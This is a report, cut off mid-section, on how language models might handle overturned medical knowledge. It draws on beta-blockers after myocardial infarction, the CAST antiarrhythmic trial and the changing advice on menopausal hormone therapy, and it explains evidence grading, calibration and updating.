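# How AI systems should handle established knowledge that is later overturned

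## What does it mean for established knowledge to be overturned?

A medical reversal happens when better evidence shows that an accepted medical practice is no better than the one it replaced, or is worse. Reversals matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn from text written both before and after a reversal, and many people now ask them health questions.

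A 60-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago asks a chatbot whether he still needs his beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. Cardiologists reopened the blocked artery, and his heart now pumps normally. He has taken the drug every day since, and it makes him tired.

For decades, doctors routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack. Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues (2026), in *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, trace the practice to trials from before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries. In one of them, 7.2% of patients on the beta-blocker propranolol died, against 9.8% on a placebo. An analysis from the late 1990s found that long-term use reduced deaths by 23%, and guidelines came to recommend the drugs for life. Newer trials in patients whose hearts pumped normally had quite different results. The American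 College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) reports the pooled results of five such trials, with 17,801 patients. Over about three and a half years, 8.1% of those on a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not on one.

Official advice has only partly caught up. The American guideline of 2025 still recommends starting a beta-blocker within a day of a heart attack in every patient who can safely take one, while separate American advice on long-term heart disease is to reassess the need after a year in patients like him. Cosentino and colleagues note that guideline committees have yet to take in the latest of the five trials. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that they should now drop routine long-term use in this group. (Jernberg is an author of one of the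 trials.)

The five trials tested whether to start the drug, but this man wants to stop. Two other trials tested stopping, and their results disagree. In a Korean trial of 2,540 stable patients, which the American College of Cardiology reported in March 2026, 7.2% of those who stopped died, had another heart attack or went into hospital with heart failure, against 9% of those who continued. In the other trial, of 3,698 patients, those who stopped had a 16% higher rate of a broader set of bad outcomes that included any hospital admission for heart or circulatory disease. When researchers pooled the two trials on that broader measure, stopping narrowly passed the safety limit they had set in advance. According to Drug Topics (2026), stopping abruptly can itself bring on a heart attack.

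So a good answer would be that the case for the pill has weakened for someone in his position, that he may have another reason to take it, and that he should talk to his doctor before changing anything. If a model based its answer on the bulk of what doctors have written, the answer would be to take the pill for life.

### Reversal and the changes that resemble it

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, define reversals as practices that randomised trials have found to be "no better than a prior or lesser standard of care", which may mean doing nothing. They counted a practice as established if a guideline contained it or they could show that doctors used it outside research. Reviewers for the journal eLife asked whether this was too permissive, and would have liked proof that guidelines had recommended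 each practice or that doctors used it widely. The objection has some force for this report, because a practice that a few hospitals tried leaves much less in the written record than one that every textbook taught.

Replacement is the change people most often mistake for reversal. In *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015) illustrate replacement with two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Alteplase still worked, but tenecteplase replaced it because it worked better. Their example of reversal is a group of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack and turned out to be ineffective or harmful. A patient who gets old advice after a replacement misses an improvement, while after a reversal he bears the side effects and cost of a treatment that never helped him.

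Most changes to guidelines are neither. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and sorted 1,709 changes into 12 kinds. The largest group was new recommendations, with 541. Others altered a dose, a threshold, a test or a procedure, and some widened or narrowed the group of patients that a recommendation covered. A change in who is covered is a revision, but it can contain a reversal for some patients, as with beta-blockers after a heart attack. Doctors grade the heart's pumping by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main chamber that leaves with each beat. Below 40%, nobody disputes that the drugs save lives. Between 40% and 49%, pooled data on 1,885 patients show a 25% lower rate of death, heart attack and heart failure. At 50% and above,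 the benefit disappears. It would therefore be false to say in general that beta-blockers don't work after a heart attack. The old trials may also well have been right about the patients of their day, since the care given alongside the drug has changed.

A journal retracts a paper when its data or analysis cannot be trusted, whether because of honest error or fraud. This removes one piece of evidence for a treatment, but other evidence may still support it. A practice can also be overturned even if the papers that first supported it are not retracted, so a model that checked only for retractions would miss most of the cases this report covers. Retracting a paper is also different from withdrawing a drug's approval. The US Food and Drug Administration approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after further research showed that the drug did not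 help patients live longer. Herrera-Perez and colleagues discuss this case as a reversal.

Finally, official wording can change when the evidence has not. The GRADE Working Group developed a widely used scheme for rating medical evidence. Its home page, *What is GRADE?*, explains that committees weigh costs, fairness, feasibility and what patients will accept alongside study results. A committee that weighs these differently can turn a strong recommendation into a conditional one without any new trials. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether a change in wording reflects new evidence. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bladder cancer drug, sacituzumab govitecan, that European urologists recommended considering in 2024 and dropped in 2025, after its American approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A reader who wants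 to know whether the drug failed a trial has to find out why the approval was withdrawn.

### How medicine weighs evidence

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the treatment. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, illness, habits and even things nobody measured, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. An observational study compares people who chose or received different treatments in ordinary life. These studies are cheaper and often much larger, but they are open to confounding, in which a third factor affects both who gets the treatment and how well they do.

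Heart bypass surgery shows how observational evidence can mislead. Surgeons usually stop the heart and let a machine pump the blood. In the 1990s, observational studies linked operating on a beating heart with better early results, and the technique became popular again. Surgeons may have been choosing it for patients who would have done well anyway. The advantage did not hold up in trials that randomly assigned patients to one operation or the other. In one trial of 2,203 patients, those who had the beating-heart operation were 28% more likely to have died after five years. Another trial, with 4,752 patients, found no difference.

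Randomised trials leave uncertainty as well. In the pooled beta-blocker trials, the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of bad outcomes in the two groups, was 0.97, meaning the rate was 3% lower with the drug. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.07, so the data are reasonably compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 13% reduction to a 7% increase. In the definition of a reversal, "no better" nearly always means that researchers looked hard for a benefit and did not find one, and that any remaining benefit is probably small.

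What a trial measures also matters. Waiting for deaths takes years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For colon cancer that had spread to the liver, some doctors pumped chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery, and the tumours responded more. But in a trial of 290 patients, median survival was 14.7 months for those who had the drugs through the liver artery and 14.8 months for those who had them through a vein. The heartbeat drugs above failed in a similar way, with far worse consequences.

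A single study can mislead, so researchers write systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on one question by a fixed method. Many include a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically. Medical societies and public bodies then use these reviews to write guidelines, which are sets of recommendations issued with a date.

The GRADE scheme rates the certainty of a body of evidence, meaning confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. Randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. Reviewers then mark the evidence down for flaws in how the studies were run (risk of bias), results that disagree (inconsistency), patients or treatments that differ somewhat from those in question (indirectness), signs that unwelcome results went unpublished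 (publication bias) and estimates that are too vague (imprecision).

The same data can receive different ratings because imprecision depends on the question. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia, where pooled trials show 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the question is whether steroids prevent any deaths, the whole interval lies on one side of zero and the rating stays the same. If a panel decides that only a reduction of 10 or more per 1,000 would matter to patients, the interval crosses that threshold and the rating drops.

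The scheme has four levels. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a systematic review on jaw disorders, interprets them along these lines:

| Certainty | How close the true effect is to the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | Very probably close |
| Moderate | Probably close, though it could differ substantially |
| Low | It may differ substantially |
| Very low | It probably differs substantially |

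### What a language model has to go on

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Each prediction slightly adjusts billions of numerical settings. This process doesn't reliably record when a claim was made or remove it when a later trial contradicts it. An article from 1990 that recommends lifelong beta-blockers and one from 2025 that questions them adjust the same settings, and there are far more articles of the first kind. The older text also doesn't indicate that its claims were later challenged. For example, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) includes as a test item the belief that lockable storage containers reduce self-poisoning. A trial later overturned this belief, but it reads like any other confident, well-supported recommendation.

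The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model has little or no training text. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Accuracy fell gradually as the current guideline got more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that newer advice appears less often in the training text because fewer people have had time to cite it.

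Retrieval finds relevant documents for a model to use when it answers, so it can supply the November 2025 analysis to a model that finished training before then. It doesn't settle what the model should do when the search returns both that analysis and a guideline that disagrees with it. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the effect of search tools ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%.

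### Consensus, evidence and changing one's mind

Current consensus and evidence quality are easily confused. Current consensus is the view found in guidelines and held by most experts in a field at a given date. Evidence quality is how far the studies behind a claim can be trusted to give the true effect. Consensus usually matches what the evidence supports, since experts read the studies, but the two can differ.

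Stroke patients who cannot move are at risk of blood clots in the legs. National guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent them, although Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that there was a lack of trials in people who had just had a stroke. A trial of about 2,500 such patients, reported in 2009, found clots in 10% of those with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those without. Adverse events affected 5% of the stocking group and 1% of the others. In 2008, one could say with confidence that stockings were standard care, but not that they worked, because nobody had properly tested them in these patients.

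A model that kept the two questions apart would still need to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its claims are right. Of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be true. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of how models respond when patients dispute a diagnosis, found that the models rated their confidence in almost every leading diagnosis at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings this similar give patients little help in telling reliable answers from unreliable ones.

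Updating means changing one's confidence in a claim by the amount that new evidence warrants. In probability theory, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a treatment an 80% chance of working, or odds of 4 to 1. A large, careful trial then finds no benefit, and this result is, say, eight times likelier if the treatment is useless. The odds fall to 4 to 8, or about 33%. The same finding from a small, sloppy trial might be only one and a half times likelier if the treatment is useless, so confidence should fall only to about 73%. A model would update too little if it stayed at 80% after the large trial, and too much if it dropped to 33% after the small one.

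When the current consensus conflicts with the quality of the evidence, which should a model follow? How should it express uncertainty to the person asking? How could anyone check that it revises its answers when it should, and only then?

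## How did a trial of heart-rhythm drugs overturn accepted practice?

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because they expected this to prevent sudden death. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found that patients on two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, died at about two and a half times the rate of patients on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but doctors had been wrong to assume that this would reduce deaths.

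### The case for suppressing extra beats

The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reports that between 8% and 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart's rhythm had failed.

Many heart attack survivors had ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers before the next normal beat is due. People with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppressed these beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives.

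The evidence that extra beats predicted death was good. CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, a record of the study that preceded CAST, cites population studies in which the beats added to the risk independently of heart damage, which can cause both extra beats and sudden death. Some patients had died while wearing a portable heart monitor, and the recordings showed an extra beat setting off the fatal rhythm. It was even easier to show that the drugs suppressed the beats, because a doctor could record a patient's heartbeat before and after treatment.

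Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats with a drug made patients live longer. A drug acts on the whole heart, so it can remove the extra beats and do damage in some other way. The beats were a surrogate endpoint, and even a surrogate that truly causes death can mislead if the drug causes more deaths than it prevents.

The existing trials were discouraging. According to the registry entry, beta-blockers were the only rhythm drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they may have done so through their other effects. No other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, and several trials had not shown even a trend toward one. Supporters of the theory replied that most of these trials were small, had not selected patients with frequent extra beats and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. These criticisms were fair, but they were only reasons the theory might still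 be true.

### A pilot study too small to count deaths

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the US government body that funds heart research, began with a pilot study. MedPath's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study* records that a full trial seemed premature in 1981–82 because researchers did not yet know which drugs worked best. Between July 1983 and the summer of 1985, researchers randomly assigned 502 patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or a placebo, and followed each for a year.

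The pilot showed that researchers could recruit such patients, adjust their doses and get them to keep taking the pills. It was too small to show whether the drugs saved lives. If 10% of patients had died, for example, each group of about 100 would have had about ten deaths, and researchers could not have told whether a difference of three deaths was due to a drug or to chance. The institute found the results encouraging enough to pay for a full trial.

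### What CAST did and found

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour with mild symptoms or none. Their average age was 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The trial excluded people who had fainted because of their rhythm disturbance, since they had a stronger reason for treatment.

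Before randomisation, every patient tried one or more of the drugs in a run-in period. The investigators wanted to know whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, so they randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Of the 2,309 patients who entered the run-in by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) responded. Each of them was randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favoured the theory that suppression saved lives, because it excluded patients whose extra beats continued and because deaths during the run-in, when everyone was on a drug, did not count against the drugs.

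An independent safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial by a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, describes the board as surprised by what it found. *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first publication, states that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drug group had 33 arrhythmia deaths or nonfatal cardiac arrests, and the placebo group had 9.

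The institute stopped this part of the trial that month. Trials stopped early because of a striking result tend to exaggerate it, but even the low end of the confidence interval meant 60% more deaths. NEJM Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, caused another 17 and 5.

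A doctor could have treated dozens of these patients attentively and seen nothing wrong. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that even the drug companies' existing data on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of a danger this serious. The death rate among patients taking the drugs, 7.7% over ten months, was about what doctors expected in people who had recently had a heart attack. It looked alarming only beside the placebo group's unusually low rate of 3.0%. There were no milder warnings either, since fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups.

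### The third drug

The interim results did not show clear harm from moricizine, so the investigators continued testing it alone in a trial that became known as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they enrolled patients sooner after a heart attack, accepted only patients with weaker hearts, and allowed a higher dose. They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks so that this time they could count early deaths fairly.

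In those first two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of those not taking it. The trial stopped early in August 1991, partly because of these results and partly because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 long-term deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence that moricizine was harmful, and not just ineffective, therefore comes from the first two weeks.

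### Why the drugs killed people

In 1991 the investigators wrote that the mechanism was still unknown. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that now seems most likely. Flecainide blocks the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In healthy tissue the signal still spreads evenly. After a heart attack, some of the muscle may be short of blood and already conduct badly. The drug can slow the signal there so much that it stops in one place but continues slowly in another. The signal may then circle back to muscle that has had time to recover and trigger it again. This loop can repeat several times a second, until the heart no longer pumps.

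CAST's data fit this account. More than a third of the patients had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Among those on encainide or flecainide, the risk was particularly high after a type of heart attack that often leaves some muscle alive but short of blood. But researchers came up with this explanation after the trial, and it would be a mistake to trust it as readily as cardiologists trusted the theory about extra beats.

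### How quickly doctors changed course

The news reached patients and doctors at the same time. The New York Times reported it on its front page on 26 April 1989, more than three months before the journal article appeared. Maloney writes that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs, and that doctors had to advise worried callers while knowing no more than the callers did. The US Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturers urged doctors to use the drugs only for immediately life-threatening rhythms.

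Sales of the two drugs and their closest relatives fell by 75%, according to Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. Sales of the wider family of sodium-blocking drugs fell by only 12% in 1990. The first group had held at most a fifth of the market, so its losses are enough to explain that whole fall. Sales of the older drugs, which CAST had not tested, seem to have held up. Doctors had stopped using the drugs that failed, but many still accepted the idea behind them. Four years after CAST's first results, Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) pooled the available trials and found higher mortality when drugs from the wider family were used routinely after a heart attack.

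The death toll is disputed. Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, write that rhythm drugs probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Anderson and colleagues looked for such a toll in American death rates from coronary disease. They found a steady decline from 1982 to 1991, with no bump as the new drugs came and went, and concluded that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have shown up. But they also found that the new drugs had not enlarged the market for rhythm drugs. If patients had moved from one harmful drug to another, national death rates would have shown no bump either. Their analysis is therefore evidence against a surge of deaths from the new drugs, but it provides little evidence about the harm done by the whole family.

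### What flecainide is still for

The preliminary report limited its conclusion to people with few or no symptoms after a heart attack, and said it was unknown whether the results applied to others. Flecainide remains one of the most effective drugs for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. Some of them carry a dose to take when an episode starts. Doctors also use it for certain other fast rhythms, including dangerous ones that exercise or strong emotion can trigger in people with a rare inherited disorder. So "Flecainide was found to be deadly" is a poor summary of CAST, and a chatbot that repeated it could frighten someone into stopping a drug that suits them.

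Karakasis and colleagues think guidelines have applied CAST's result too broadly. The guidelines came to rule out flecainide in many kinds of structural heart disease, including kinds that CAST never studied. Several recent observational studies found no excess deaths among people with stable coronary disease who took flecainide. In one, flecainide patients had a three-year death rate of 9.1%, against 19.3% for similar patients on other rhythm drugs. But doctors may well have given flecainide to the healthier patients, and in the largest study, people with seriously narrowed arteries had nearly four times the rate of bad outcomes on flecainide or a closely related drug as on sotalol, another rhythm drug. Karakasis and colleagues accept that such data cannot justify a change in practice without better trials. The wider ban may be too cautious, but CAST's finding still holds for people who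 have had a recent heart attack.

### What one could have known in 1986

By the summer of 1986 the pilot was complete and flecainide was coming onto the American market. Sung and Holman warn against calling the error obvious in hindsight, because philosophers have drawn rival lessons from the case. Some blame too much trust in biological reasoning, some blame too little attention to the biology, and Holman blames the drug industry. Each can fit the case to their own explanation because they all know how it ended.

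Some of the evidence also went unpublished for years. Hampton (2015), writing for the James Lind Library, recalls a trial that he and his colleagues completed in 1980. They gave a related drug, lorcainide, to 48 heart attack patients, and 9 died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The drug had suppressed the arrhythmias, as they hoped. They attributed the deaths to chance, because the trial was small and was not designed to measure deaths. Several journals rejected the paper, and it did not appear until 1993. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, argues that reviews of other trials had already revealed the danger by the late 1980s. The first, published in 1988, mostly covered lidocaine, a different drug that hospitals gave soon after a heart attack. The odds of early death were about a third higher with treatment, but the confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase.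 This was good reason to doubt rhythm drugs in general, but it did not prove that flecainide killed people.

There were other warnings. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) reported that 98% of the 65 American specialists who answered its survey had seen a rhythm drug make a patient's arrhythmia worse. Experts also disagreed more than the journals suggested, according to Holman's history of the case, which Leefmann (2021) retells in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* and accepts for the sake of argument. Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the theory, had cautioned that only a minority of patients with extra beats needed drugs. Manufacturers paid for lectures by doctors who favoured wider use, and they published the same study several times in different journals. If that history is right, anyone who judged the theory by the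 number of articles supporting it would have counted some of the evidence more than once, and a language model trained on those journals could have made the same mistake.

If a patient had asked in 1986 whether one of these drugs would help him live longer, his doctor could honestly have said that it would very probably suppress his extra heartbeats, and that many specialists were confident this would protect him. The doctor could also have said that no trial had shown such a benefit, that trials of similar drugs had been disappointing, and that the government was about to fund a large trial because nobody knew whether the drugs prolonged life.

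## Why has the advice on menopausal hormone therapy changed more than once?

Menopausal hormone therapy replaces some of the estrogen that a woman's body stops making around menopause, which American women reach at 51 on average. It works well against hot flashes and night sweats, and few doctors have ever doubted that. But doctors have changed their minds about whether it also prevents disease and how much harm it does. In the 1990s many prescribed it to protect the heart. In 2002 a large trial found that it did not protect the heart and caused several harms, and American drug labels soon carried the strongest type of warning. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to remove most of that warning.

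The trials tested whether hormones prevent disease in women who were on average about 12 years past the usual age of menopause, while the recent changes mainly concern treating symptoms in younger women. A person or a language model could easily miss this difference and wrongly summarize the history as "safe, then dangerous, then safe again". It helps to separate the trial results, experts' interpretations of them and the wording of the label, because these changed at different times.

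| Date | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Trial results | Hormones failed to protect women who already had heart disease |
| 2002 and 2004 | Trial results and interpretation | Two larger trials stopped early, and doctors largely gave up on hormones for preventing disease |
| From 2003 | Label | The FDA put warnings on the whole class of drugs |
| The years up to 2025 | Interpretation | Analyses by age convinced many experts that the risks are lower near menopause |
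| November 2025 to October 2026 | Label | The FDA asked companies to remove most of the boxed warning, and approved new labels for nine products |

### Why doctors expected hormones to protect the heart

Women tend to develop heart disease later than men, and mostly after menopause. Estrogen widens blood vessels and improves cholesterol, as *Cardiovascular Risk/Benefit Profile of MHT* explains, so replacing it seemed likely to restore some natural protection. Observational studies, mostly of estrogen alone, then found 30% to 50% fewer heart attacks and other coronary events among women who took it. The case was stronger than the one for the heart-rhythm drugs because researchers had tracked heart attacks as well as a surrogate endpoint such as cholesterol, but the women and their doctors had chosen the treatment themselves.

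Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that more than one in four American women took estrogen in the 1990s, alone or with a second hormone. Many hoped it would prevent heart disease and dementia as well as relieve symptoms.

The first large test was the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), which reported in 1998. It randomly assigned 2,763 women with coronary disease, whose average age was 67, to hormones or a placebo. After about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The hormone group had more of these events in the first year (57 against 38) and somewhat fewer later. Supporters of the treatment could still argue that it came too late for women whose arteries were already diseased, and that healthy women might benefit.

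### What the Women's Health Initiative found

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested hormones in mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. It ran two trials because estrogen alone can cause cancer of the lining of the uterus (endometrial cancer). Adding a progestin, a synthetic relative of progesterone, protects against this. In one trial, 16,608 women who still had a uterus took either estrogen plus a progestin or a placebo. In the other, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy took either estrogen alone or a placebo. Both trials tested only one type of estrogen pill, at one dose.

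The investigators had planned to follow the women on the combined pill for 8.5 years. On 9 July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the National Institutes of Health announced that this trial was stopping. The increase in breast cancer had passed the safety limit, NEJM Clinician reported. The estrogen-alone trial stopped in 2004, after about seven years, because the women taking estrogen had more strokes and showed no sign of protection for the heart.

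The first published results, as extra or fewer cases for every 10,000 women treated for a year, were as follows:

| Outcome | Estrogen plus progestin (2002) | Estrogen alone (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 7 more | No clear difference |
| Stroke | 8 more | 12 more |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 8 more | No clear difference |
| Invasive breast cancer | 8 more | No clear difference |
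| Bowel cancer | 6 fewer | No clear difference |
| Hip fracture | 5 fewer | 6 fewer |

For any one woman these risks were small. There were eight extra breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women on the combined pill, and women taking it were no more likely to die during the trial. A woman who can't sleep because of night sweats might reasonably accept those odds. But the trial tested whether doctors should give hormones to healthy women to prevent disease, and even a small net harm is enough to rule that out. The investigators concluded that nobody should start or continue the combined pill to prevent coronary disease.

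Two companion studies tested hormones against dementia in women aged 65 to 79, and found more probable dementia instead of less.

Prescriptions fell sharply after July 2002, including among younger women who had just reached menopause. According to the FDA (2025), about 2 million American women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for estrogen pills, patches or similar products in 2020. There were about 41 million women of roughly that age, so only about 5% were using them.

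In 2003 the FDA began approving new labels for the whole class of menopausal hormone products. The labels eventually included a boxed warning, the most prominent kind the agency can require. The warning listed cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, but did not say how the risks differed by age. It also appeared on low-dose vaginal creams and tablets, even though the Women's Health Initiative had not tested them and they release much less hormone into the blood.

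### Why the observational studies misled

Confounding was probably part of the reason. Women who took hormones in the 1980s and 1990s tended to be wealthier and healthier than those who didn't, and they saw doctors more often. Researchers could adjust for smoking and weight, but probably not for every difference between the groups.

Many observational studies can also miss early harm like that seen in HERS, because they compare women who are already taking a drug with women who are not. A woman who had a heart attack three months after starting hormones might have died or stopped taking them before such a study began. The remaining users had come through the riskiest period unharmed.

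The two kinds of study also covered different women. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compared 26 randomised trials with 47 observational studies. Heart attacks were 21% less common among hormone users in the observational studies, while the trials showed no such benefit and found 14% more strokes. But the women in the trials were older, and more of them were already ill, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in how hormones affect younger and older women.

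The observational studies were right about some risks. Kim and colleagues found more blood clots in the veins with hormone therapy, 32% more in the observational studies and 70% more in the trials. Earlier studies had also linked long use to between 8% and 30% more breast cancer, and the increase in the combined-pill trial was 26%.

### Does it matter when a woman starts?

*Neurokinin Antagonists to Treat Vasomotor Symptoms*, a review of treatments for hot flashes, describes a theory of a "window of opportunity" for hormone therapy close to menopause. A woman of 52 usually has fairly healthy arteries, and estrogen may help keep them that way. A woman of 72 is more likely to have fatty deposits in hers. Estrogen makes blood clot more readily, and a clot in a narrowed artery can cause a heart attack or stroke.

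This theory holds that hormones do less harm in women who start them early. It also makes the bolder claim that hormones protect these women's hearts. The evidence for the two claims differs.

Longer follow-up of the Women's Health Initiative, published in 2013, supported the modest claim that hormone therapy has better results in younger women than in older women. The investigators counted the main serious illnesses and deaths together. The combined pill led to 12 extra events per 10,000 women a year among women in their fifties, compared with 38 among women in their seventies. Estrogen alone led to 19 fewer events in the younger group and 51 more in the older group. Even in their fifties, then, women on the combined pill did slightly worse on this measure, although it did not count relief from hot flashes.

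Critics of the original trials also objected that most participants had few symptoms, unlike the women who usually ask for treatment. Rossouw, Aragaki and colleagues (2025), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms*, addressed this by looking separately at participants who had moderate or severe hot flashes or night sweats when they enrolled. They made up about one in seven of the 27,347 women in the two trials. The outcome was a broad one that included heart attacks, strokes caused by clots, operations to reopen arteries and deaths from cardiovascular disease. A hazard ratio below 1 favours hormones:

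| Age at enrolment | Estrogen alone: hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Estrogen plus progestin: hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59 | 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35) | 0.84 (0.44 to 1.57) |
| 60 to 69 | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.90) | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.39) |
| 70 to 79 | 1.95 (1.06 to 3.59) | 3.22 (1.36 to 7.63) |

Among women in their seventies, this came to 217 extra events per 10,000 women a year on estrogen alone and 382 on the combined pill. Estrogen alone reduced symptoms by 41% at every age, but the combined pill reduced them by 59% in women in their fifties and had no clear effect in women in their seventies.

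Rossouw and colleagues concluded that the results support using hormones to treat symptoms in women in their fifties, being cautious about starting them in women in their sixties, and avoiding them in women aged 70 and over. In a note quoted in I.M. Matters (2025), an editor at the journal called this the best available evidence on the question.

The analysis is still much better evidence of harm in older women than of safety in younger ones. The interval for women in their fifties on estrogen alone runs from a 47% reduction to a 35% increase, and the interval for the combined pill is even wider. Shaughnessy, who appraised the analysis for family doctors, points out that none of the differences in women under 70 was statistically significant and that the analysis did not cover cancer, hip fractures or overall deaths. The estimates for the oldest group are also uncertain, because they come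 from only 392 women. These results give little support to the bolder claim that early treatment protects the heart.

The analysis used data that the investigators had finished collecting in 2012, so only the interpretation changed in September 2025.

### What left the warning box and what stayed

The FDA held a meeting of invited experts on 17 July 2025 and then asked for public comments. On 10 November it asked manufacturers to change their labels, and on 12 February 2026 it approved the first six revised labels.

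| Risk | Boxed warning | Rest of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Removed | Warning stays |
| Breast cancer | Removed | Warning stays |
| Probable dementia | Removed | Warning removed |
| Endometrial cancer | Stays on estrogen-only pills, patches and other products that act on the whole body; removed from the others | No removal requested |

The advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time was also removed from the box. Labels for products that act on the whole body now include a suggestion to consider starting treatment for moderate to severe hot flashes before age 60 or within ten years of menopause, along with trial data on women in their fifties. Labels for vaginal products now have a shorter safety section.

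Some accounts of the change are inaccurate about the dementia warning. *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, which FDA commissioner Makary published with Nguyen and colleagues on the day of the announcement, states that all the underlying information on adverse events would remain in the package insert. But the agency's own notice asks companies to remove the dementia warning from the whole label. The stated reason is that the dementia studies enrolled women of 65 and over, much older than those who usually start treatment.

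The new labels still rule out many women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA updates labels on multiple menopausal hormone therapies* (2026) lists who should not use each of the six products. All six labels exclude women who have had a clot in the deep veins or lungs, and five explicitly exclude those who have had breast cancer. The sixth, for a vaginal ring, instead excludes women with a known or suspected estrogen-dependent tumour.

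### The FDA's case

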